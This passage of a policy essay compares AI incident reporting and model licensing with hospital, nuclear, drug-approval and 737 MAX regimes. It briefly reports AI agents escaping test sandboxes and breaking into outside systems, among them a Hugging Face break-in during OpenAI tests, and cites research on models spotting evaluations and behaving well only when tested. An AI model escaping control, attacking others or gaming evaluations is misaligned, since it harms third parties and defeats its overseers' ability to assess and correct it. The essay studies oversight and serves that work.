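HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) began with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened their records, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases that this screening flagged. They found 302 instances of harm from medical care, from temporary injuries to deaths, though not all of them involved an error. The investigators described each event to the hospital concerned, and 189 of the 195 hospitals answered, covering 293 events. All 189 had an incident reporting system, but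 those systems had captured 40 of the 293 events, which gives a national estimate of 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Administrators mainly attributed the missing reports to staff not seeing events as reportable, rather than to fear of blame. This was probably the case for 62% of all the events, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, since hospitals train them to do so, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher than 14%, because the investigators asked about events two years old and some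 hospitals may have withheld documents for fear of lawsuits.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025, in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Of 770 patients, 299 had suffered harm, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 of the events, or about 35%, and missed 49%. The investigators could not tell whether the hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

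Much of the rise from 14% to 35% may have come from counting more ways of finding events, not from staff reporting more, though HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* allows that hospitals may have improved. The later study also counted other kinds of surveillance, and hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

Few of the captured events led to changes. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. In the second, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 events on which the inspector general had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Legal duties to report outside the hospital did not work well either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals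 to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals had reported five.

Like the hospitals, AI developers can miss their own incidents. Anthropic noticed three intrusions by its own agents only after the news about OpenAI. Until then, a law requiring the company to report what it discovers would have produced no reports of them. However, developers can record an agent's actions in far more detail than a hospital can chart a patient's treatment, so the inspector general's method would be easy to copy. Outside reviewers could draw a random sample of transcripts, count the escapes and other serious events in them, and compare the total with the reports the developer filed. A large gap would show that the developer was missing incidents or hiding them.

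### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants have reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of event. Operators first notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), normally over a dedicated emergency system, and for many events must also send a full written report. The table lists the main triggers from two sections of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*.

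| Deadline | What the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency, or a departure from the plant's technical rules that the emergency provisions allow |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the technical rules require, activation of the reactor's protection system while it is running, or a safety event that will be the subject of a news release |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to the plant's safety barriers, or a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job |
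| 60 days | A written report with causes, consequences, corrective actions and any similar past events at the plant |

The NRC says it requires immediate notification because it may need to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to answer public concern. During an event, operators must also report changes as they happen, including any plant behaviour "that is not understood".

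Nuclear operators must report near misses, such as a fault that could have stopped a reactor from shutting down safely, even if the reactor never needed to shut down. The rule keeps the number of reports manageable with specific exceptions. Operators don't have to report a single broken component if a working backup in the same system could have done the job, or the activation of a safety system if it was part of a planned test. An AI law could use the exception for planned tests in evaluations. It would cover an agent that attacks the target its testers set up, but not one that leaves the sandbox and attacks somebody else, because that wasn't part of the plan.

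NRC staff proposed shortening even this list by dropping reports on non-emergency events that are unimportant to safety, that need no prompt action, or that the agency learns about in other ways.

The operators also have their own system. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry. Utilities pay for it, and their chief executives make up its board. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Gallier's (2026) interview with an INPO executive vice president, describes how it works. Every station sends INPO data on its equipment, output and events. INPO compares the stations, sends teams of peers to review them, and documents any serious gap and its causes. When an event at one plant has lessons for others, INPO writes a report with recommendations and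 sends it to the industry.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after Chernobyl, does the same internationally. It expects members to carry out the recommendations in its most important reports, and its review teams check how well they have done so, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. Hospitals often lacked this follow-up, since most of the harm they recorded led to no change.

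Place said that every year since 2020 the industry had beaten its target for reducing "consequential events", the precursors of more serious ones, and that it was making good progress towards halving them within the decade. The figures reflect well on the members of the organisation that produced them, and outsiders cannot easily check them. *Nuclear (Information) Power*, a Union of Concerned Scientists blog post, praises INPO for sharing solutions as well as problems, but complains that INPO's reports are so secret that the author could not cite one. It is also impossible to separate the effect of reporting from the effects of plant licensing, inspections and operator training.

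Japan's experience before the 2011 Fukushima disaster is a warning against relying on procedures alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Critical safety problems persisted even though formal compliance procedures were in place.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

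ASRS and INPO share several features that hospital systems often lacked. Reporters have reason to trust the recipient, since NASA cannot punish a pilot and the utilities run INPO themselves. Specialists read the reports and can ask for more. Reporters hear what came of their reports, and the analysts see enough similar events to recognise a pattern. The NRC gets reports even though it can punish those who file them, but it stations inspectors at every plant, who would probably notice an unexplained shutdown.

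The AI laws give the bodies that receive incident reports some of the NRC's role but not its inspectors. In the EU, the same body receives the reports and imposes the fines. California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is closer to the aviation model of keeping those two roles separate. Developers also get little information in return, because Cal OES may not share one company's report with another.

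Whether AI could support a better reporting system depends on how it differs from other industries. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI because weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events. They reply that civilian nuclear power is the better comparison, since it too is a useful technology that could cause accidents too large for any company to compensate. This answers the objection about weapons but does not establish that a reporting system built for reactors or airliners would work for AI models.

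Only about half a dozen companies build frontier AI, so readers will be able to tell which one a report came from even with the name removed. ASRS can promise anonymity because it receives reports from thousands of pilots. Nuclear plants don't report anonymously. Their written reports to the NRC name the plant and give the telephone number of someone who can explain the event. AI companies could report in the same way and keep the identities of individual employees confidential.

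Even a few companies can produce many incidents, because one developer can run thousands of agents at once. The California governor's office spoke of dozens of recent escapes and attacks. The greater difficulty is that developers describe incidents in different ways. INPO's stations, including those abroad, all began reporting the same data only about three years ago, when INPO was more than 40 years old. AI developers would save a lot of time by agreeing on a common format now. If many reports then arrived, the authority could copy ASRS, which reads every report quickly and fully analyzes only some. INPO already uses AI to tag incoming events by type.

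Competition is a harder problem. AI developers want the same customers, and a frank account of an accident can reveal how a company trains its models. INPO has a similar problem with new companies that are designing reactors. Place said they want to protect their intellectual property, so INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements before it can talk to some of them. He also said that a serious accident at any plant creates trouble for the whole industry, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate anyway. The same is probably true of AI, but the companies that signed the White House accord have no shared staff to inspect them.

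**Models change within months.** A developer may replace a model before anyone finishes investigating it, which would make many findings about that model obsolete, whereas a corrected chart or a repainted X stays useful for years. Findings about the conditions around a model last longer, because a new model would not remove the unmonitored tests and unsealed test environments that contributed to the incidents of 2026. Place similarly points out that new reactor designs will still have people who make mistakes.

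Kierans and colleagues also cite work by Rismani and colleagues, who applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to machine learning. The methods found hazards, but developers also had to monitor systems continuously after release. An incident report is therefore likely to become outdated unless the developer updates it, as the EU's Code requires while an incident remains open.

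**The cause may be unknown.** Investigators can't establish why a model chose one action over another as reliably as they can establish why an engine part broke. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and the three outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning and still put different weight on the agents' motives. This limits what an AI investigation can achieve, but it is a poor reason not to report. Under the nuclear rules, operators give the cause "if known" and must report behaviour they cannot explain. The hospital studies suggest that waiting for a clear cause is dangerous, since staff often failed to report harm because they saw no error behind it.

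**Publication may help attackers.** An account of how agents escaped a sandbox could show other people how to make their agents do it. ASRS partly addresses this problem by sending its alerts first to the organisation that can remove the hazard. Software companies similarly use coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes once the maker has fixed it. This works less well for models, because a developer may not know how to train a dangerous tendency away and cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some details should therefore stay secret for longer than in ordinary software. But INPO's secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the nuclear industry learns from its mistakes.

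### An investigation board and a confidential channel

LawAI's 2026 proposal to give Cal OES investigative powers is the most detailed plan for creating a body like the NTSB for AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked at OpenAI's invitation and did not examine the company's conduct. With the power to compel evidence, they could have questioned the executives who received the employees' warnings.

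Such investigations would be easier if, as Kierans and colleagues propose, NIST, the US standards agency, expanded its voluntary framework for managing AI risk so that developers document their safety trade-offs and the reasons for them. An investigator could then read why a company let a test continue, instead of relying on what its staff remembered months later.

LawAI would build these powers into an existing state office. A separate board could find it easier to get candid answers. The NTSB gets them partly because it does not punish anyone and its reports cannot be used in a damages suit. If AI investigators shared everything with the Attorney General, employees would have reason to bring a lawyer and say little. But sharing nothing would make it harder to hold a negligent company to account. Aviation deals with this by letting the FAA and the courts gather their own evidence. A state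 would also struggle to find enough experts for a board that might handle only a few major cases a year, which is an argument for a national one.

A board would investigate serious incidents after they happened, but the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring needed something closer to ASRS. Their warning stayed inside the company, much as the United pilots' warning did in 1974. California's confidential portal only partly meets this need, because it belongs to the government that enforces the law. The alerts that LawAI proposes would warn developers of hazards, as ASRS alerts warn airports. To play NASA's role for AI, an agency would need technical staff and no power to punish. It could remove names from reports, telephone the people who filed them and tell other companies what to check.

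The UK AI Security Institute nearly fits that description, since it tests frontier models and does not regulate them. But it ran the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Any country that gave the job to its testing institute would need somebody else to investigate the institute's own accidents.

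## Licensing companies and approving models

A licence would let the authorities refuse permission before anything goes wrong, as the NRC can when a company wants to run a reactor, whereas an incident report reaches them afterwards. In the debate about AI, people use "licensing" for several arrangements that give officials very different amounts of power.

| | What officials examine | When | Who decides | What a refusal means |
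|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company's identity and its list of models | When it starts work that the law covers | An agency, which mostly keeps records | Officials can reject an incomplete form, but they do not judge safety |
| Developer licence | The company's security, test procedures, staff and past conduct | Before it trains or releases frontier models, and at each renewal | A licensing agency | The company may not do the licensed work at all |
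| Model approval | One model's test results and safeguards | After training, before release or internal use | An agency, often relying on outside evaluators | That model stays on the shelf until the company fixes it and applies again |
| Power to block | Evidence that one model is too dangerous | At any time | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | The developer needs no permission, but must stop if it receives an order |

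The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on registration and did not include a licence for developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the official who receives incident reports would also receive the registrations and license "independent verification organisations", the outside bodies that check developers' safety work.

A developer licence can set conditions on work done before a model is finished, such as how well a company must seal its test environments. Under model approval, a regulator assesses the finished model, which may fail even if the company's procedures were excellent or be harmless even if the company was careless.

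Requiring approval for a model differs from giving officials a power to block it mainly in what happens when they do nothing. A model that needs approval stays unreleased until officials agree, while one they can only block is released unless they act in time. An understaffed agency therefore causes delay if approval is required, and lets dangerous models through if it only has a power to block.

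### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that capabilities spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and, possibly, licences to deploy or even develop frontier models, but warned that licensing could protect established companies. Some of its authors worked for such companies. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers that ran programmes for risk management, testing before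 release and incident reporting.

Congress did not act on it. The two senators returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill requires testing but not approval, because it sets no result that a model must achieve. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asking for less at the time. He wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and their plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

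By June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of trying to lock in his company's dominance. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It gave legislators several ways to stop an unsafe model, from fines to restrictions on models already in use. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

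In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill with a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under the proposal, the government could block certain models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. They published no text, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

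In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an AI approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Later that month Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was much narrower than Hinton's proposal. It would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, reached California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

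This threshold describes the size of the danger, so officials would not have to wait for 50 people to die. They would still have found it hard to act after the Hugging Face break-in. Cyberattacks are on the list, but this one caused small losses, and a court would have wanted evidence that a far worse attack was imminent.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson telling Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. The draft bill follows the framework only loosely. It made court enforcement compulsory, which the framework had listed as one of several optional safeguards. It let evaluators certify themselves, although the framework had suggested exploring licences for them. It also overrode state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only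 if it adopted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. After days of criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Three stronger bills were on the table by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime, but it is model approval in the sense used here.
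- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

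None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which means Trahan has dropped the broad override in the July version. Her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new bill. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time developers could have replaced their models more than once.

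### The federal review of new models

While Congress debated, the administration began reviewing models under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and those partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*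 (2026).

The administration says this is not licensing. Its order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation. When the White House presented its accord with the AI companies in September, the vice president praised the policy of working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

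The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from a sequence of events that the government licenses models without a statute. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers the next day, as the Miami Herald recounts. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch but that the government had asked for a limited one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. In early August officials finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but did not publish it.

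The Center is a progressive think tank and a critic of this administration, and it infers from the timing that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration says the export order was an ordinary security measure and OpenAI agreed to a request. Still, a company that holds back a finished product until officials clear it is going through model approval, whatever term the order uses. Hashim and colleagues likewise write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The present arrangement has no published standard, no duty to give reasons and no clear route of appeal, all of which would protect the applicant and the public.

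Days after GPT-5.6 was cleared for release, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The review could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests and not in the released product.

### The argument for permission in advance

The case for licensing or approval rests on four premises:

1. A frontier model could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Paying compensation afterwards cannot repair such harm.
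3. Officials can judge in advance whether a developer or a model is safe enough.
4. The rules need to cover only a few companies, so they would not burden everyone else.

Money cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company that owed compensation. These are reasons to prefer prevention, although how far the threat of liability can encourage caution beforehand is a separate question. The two points alone do not justify requiring a licence. If officials cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a licence gives the public false confidence and delays useful products without making anyone safer.

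The argument from irreversible harm can also be made against delay, because delay can cause irreversible harm too. If holding back a model means that doctors find a treatment a year later, patients whom the treatment could have saved will die during that year. Economists have studied this trade-off in drug approval for half a century.

### Drug approval

American drug law went from letting the FDA block new drugs to requiring its approval before they could be sold. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring companies to file evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but sales could begin if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept rejecting the application as incomplete. By the time doctors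 abroad identified the drug as the cause, more than 10,000 children worldwide had been affected by severe malformations, very few of them American. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

Kelsey started refusing to approve thalidomide before anyone had linked it to birth defects, and she had no test for that harm. She could refuse because the company had to supply convincing evidence and its evidence was thin. Her case suggests that AI regulators would not need to predict exactly how a model might go wrong in order to refuse approval.

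Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after 1962, and attributed the decline to that year's drug approval law. Research productivity also fell in Britain, which had not adopted the same rules, but it fell less. So the law probably explains only part of the decline.

A later reform offers better evidence on the speed of approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA works to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. On these figures,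 slow reviews had been causing deaths, and hiring more staff did much to speed them up.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons, although the FDA disputed some of their data. This finding is relevant to any AI review with a fixed window, such as the 30 days in the June order.

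The FDA also approves drugs that turn out to be dangerous. It cleared the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated in the *Lancet* that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Mistakes on that scale are rare, but less serious safety problems often emerge after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 71 (32%) later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public alert from the FDA, though only three were withdrawn.

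The trials before approval had usually involved too few patients, over too short a time, to reveal those problems. Approved drugs therefore remain under observation, and approved models would need at least as much. But Philipson and colleagues' calculations don't transfer directly to AI. A bad drug harms patients one at a time, and the manufacturer can withdraw it when the pattern becomes visible, whereas the disaster that licensing is supposed to prevent might happen once and be very large. A fast review with a few later withdrawals would then be much less attractive.

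For lesser risks, the history of drug regulation supports funding reviewers well and giving access in stages. New drugs are tested on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, and then often on thousands. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was a crude version of staged access that let defenders use the model while officials were still deciding.

### Immature tests and scarce experts

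AI evaluators have no method as dependable as the randomised trials that drug reviewers can rely on, which statisticians have refined for decades. If a test fails to elicit a dangerous ability, the model may still have it, and a user may draw it out with a better prompt or better tools. Models can also recognise tests, so a model could pass by behaving well only when it notices one. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models of the time could tell test transcripts from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

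Developers and their critics largely agree that much of what is needed to assess frontier models is still missing. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology objects that most of the thresholds, standards and assessors OpenAI's proposal would need are also missing, and that policymakers would have to create many of them.

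Supporters can reply that uncertainty is a reason to put the burden of proof on the company, as Kelsey did. That works if officials can refuse for lack of evidence and developers can produce enough evidence to satisfy them. With current methods, nobody can show that a very capable model is safe in all circumstances, so an honest regulator applying a strict standard might have to refuse every application. Some campaigners would welcome that. Legislators who want the industry to continue would have to define an acceptable risk, and officials would then be approving models on evidence they knew to be weak.

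Licensing a developer depends less on the science of evaluation than approving a model does. An inspector does not need a theory of how models behave to check whether a sandbox can reach the open internet, whether somebody reads the alarms, or who has the authority to stop a run. Failures in these areas were among the causes of the incidents of 2026.

The shortage of experts affects both licences and approvals. The people best able to examine a frontier model mostly work for frontier developers, at salaries that no government pays. Fees on developers could help, as they did at the FDA, and Anthropic's framework suggests pooling industry money so that no evaluator depends on a single client. The alternative is to let the companies' own experts do much of the checking, as happens in American aviation.

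### The certification of the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and Congress allows it to delegate. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing's own employees has approved designs on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen.

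The MAX was an old aircraft updated with larger engines, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. An early safety assessment assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed.

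The FAA had meanwhile handed most of the certification plans back to Boeing's unit, including the assessment that covered MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and prosecutors later charged one of its pilots over what he had told the FAA. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS in both crashes, which killed 346 people in total.

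The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, partly blamed conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did work delegated by the FAA, since they were meant to use their judgment on the regulator's behalf but depended on Boeing for their careers. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

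Besides delegation, the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash contributed to the second. The agency estimated after the first crash that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the power to ground the aircraft, but it issued instructions to pilots and waited for Boeing to correct the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, in Ethiopia, when China and the European Union had already done so. Grounding a bestselling aircraft would have been extremely expensive, and officials persuaded themselves that trained pilots could cope. An AI regulator with the power to block models would face similar pressure over one that millions of customers use.

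In 2020 Congress tightened the system. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, companies must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers may not interfere with delegated work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced 1,500 engineers. American airliners had also built up an excellent safety record under delegation, despite its failure over MCAS.

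The current AI proposals would delegate less than this or roughly as much. The SAFE AI Act would send in government staff. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, whose staff are at least not the developer's employees. Anthropic's October draft would let the developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's framework had called this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggested that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would improve on the Boeing arrangement, because an evaluator could not lose its next contract by being strict.

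Under the less demanding White House accord, the six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

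### Incumbents and relocation

Only a few companies would need a licence today, and the proposed thresholds would exempt universities and start-ups. Critics answer that a licence also protects the few companies that hold one. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, evaluators and months of waiting over billions of dollars of revenue, while a new rival has to pay before it has earned anything. People are suspicious because Altman and Amodei both asked for strict rules.

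Drug regulation gives this objection some support. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that the FDA's rules greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. Large ones lost much less, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. The effect in AI might be smaller, since training a frontier model already costs so much that few newcomers try. It might also grow if training becomes more efficient, as LawAI expects. More companies would then be able to build dangerous models, and legislators would have to choose between licensing many more companies and letting them go unexamined. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would help competition but reduce safety by exempting a small company with a very capable model.

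A licence could also drive developers abroad. In May 2023, a week after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. How credible such a threat is depends on what the licence covers. If a country requires approval before a model goes on sale there, a developer gains nothing by moving, because it needs approval wherever it is based, just as a Swiss drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in America. If the country licenses training instead, a developer can avoid the licence by training elsewhere and might still sell the model at home. A legislature could close that gap by barring models from unlicensed developers, but it could not stop a company abroad from training a model for its own use.

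### Political misuse

Officials who can refuse a licence can use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Under the present secret framework, officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it early access to a new model before an election, but leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center also fears that officials might secretly require changes to a model's output about politics before allowing its release.

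Its remedy is a statute that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's framework would have the agency treat equally capable models alike, and suggests letting it act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, so that officials could not act on their own opinion of the danger. Such limits help, but an agency with clear statutory duties can still give way to political pressure. In 2009, eight years after the petition that began the dispute, a federal judge found that politics had influenced the FDA's decisions on the emergency contraceptive Plan B. Although a drug company can survive a long lawsuit, court review may come too late for an AI developer, whose model may be obsolete before the first hearing.

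Court review can also slow the government's response in an emergency. Anthropic's October draft requires Commerce to win a case before it can stop a model, so a developer with good lawyers may keep a dangerous model running for weeks. The June framework contained a better compromise, an order that takes effect immediately and lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. It is hard to see why the October draft left this out, unless Anthropic feared an administration that had already forced its models off the market.

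### Open-weight and foreign models

The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Requiring approval before publication would give officials at least one chance to examine these models. But developers in other countries publish weights too. The Center for American Progress lists DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both Chinese, among the companies building frontier models. If one of them released a model that an American regulator would have refused, Americans could still download it, and the licensing requirement would have held back only American developers.

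A government can forbid companies on its territory to host or sell an unapproved foreign model. Most businesses would then avoid the model, but criminals and hostile states would ignore the ban. Anthropic's framework therefore combines rules for developers with spending on society's defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the attackers' capability comes from. Domestic licensing is still useful if domestic developers are ahead, because it covers the most dangerous models during the months when no one else has them.

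### Internal use before any release

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations asked the Senate for independent examination of models before they are deployed, whether internally or externally (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would do this. It would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

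Thalidomide raised the same issue. While Kelsey was refusing to let the company sell it, the company gave tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experiment, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. The law barely regulated such trials until Congress and the FDA tightened the rules afterwards. A company must now submit its plans and safety data to the FDA, wait 30 days before starting the first human trial, and stop if the FDA orders a hold.

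Developers would object that they use new models internally every day for coding and research, and that a 30-day wait at each step would severely disrupt their work. A regulator could limit the requirement to models that are substantially more capable than their predecessors or that receive new kinds of access, and require only notice for the rest.

Even that would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, the kind of test that would supply the evidence for an approval. An agency can't use a test's results to decide whether the test is safe to run, but it can decide beforehand which companies are fit to run one and on what conditions. Those conditions might include a sealed environment, monitoring of every agent, and a named person with the authority to stop the test. They belong in a developer licence, but the main bills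 now before Congress concentrate on evaluating and blocking models.

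## Licensing individual engineers

A developer licence could require a company to name an employee with the authority to stop a test, but executives could still overrule or replace that employee. A professional licence would add a duty to the public, enforced by an outside body. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, outlined such a system in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it in detail in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025).

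### Sharma's proposal

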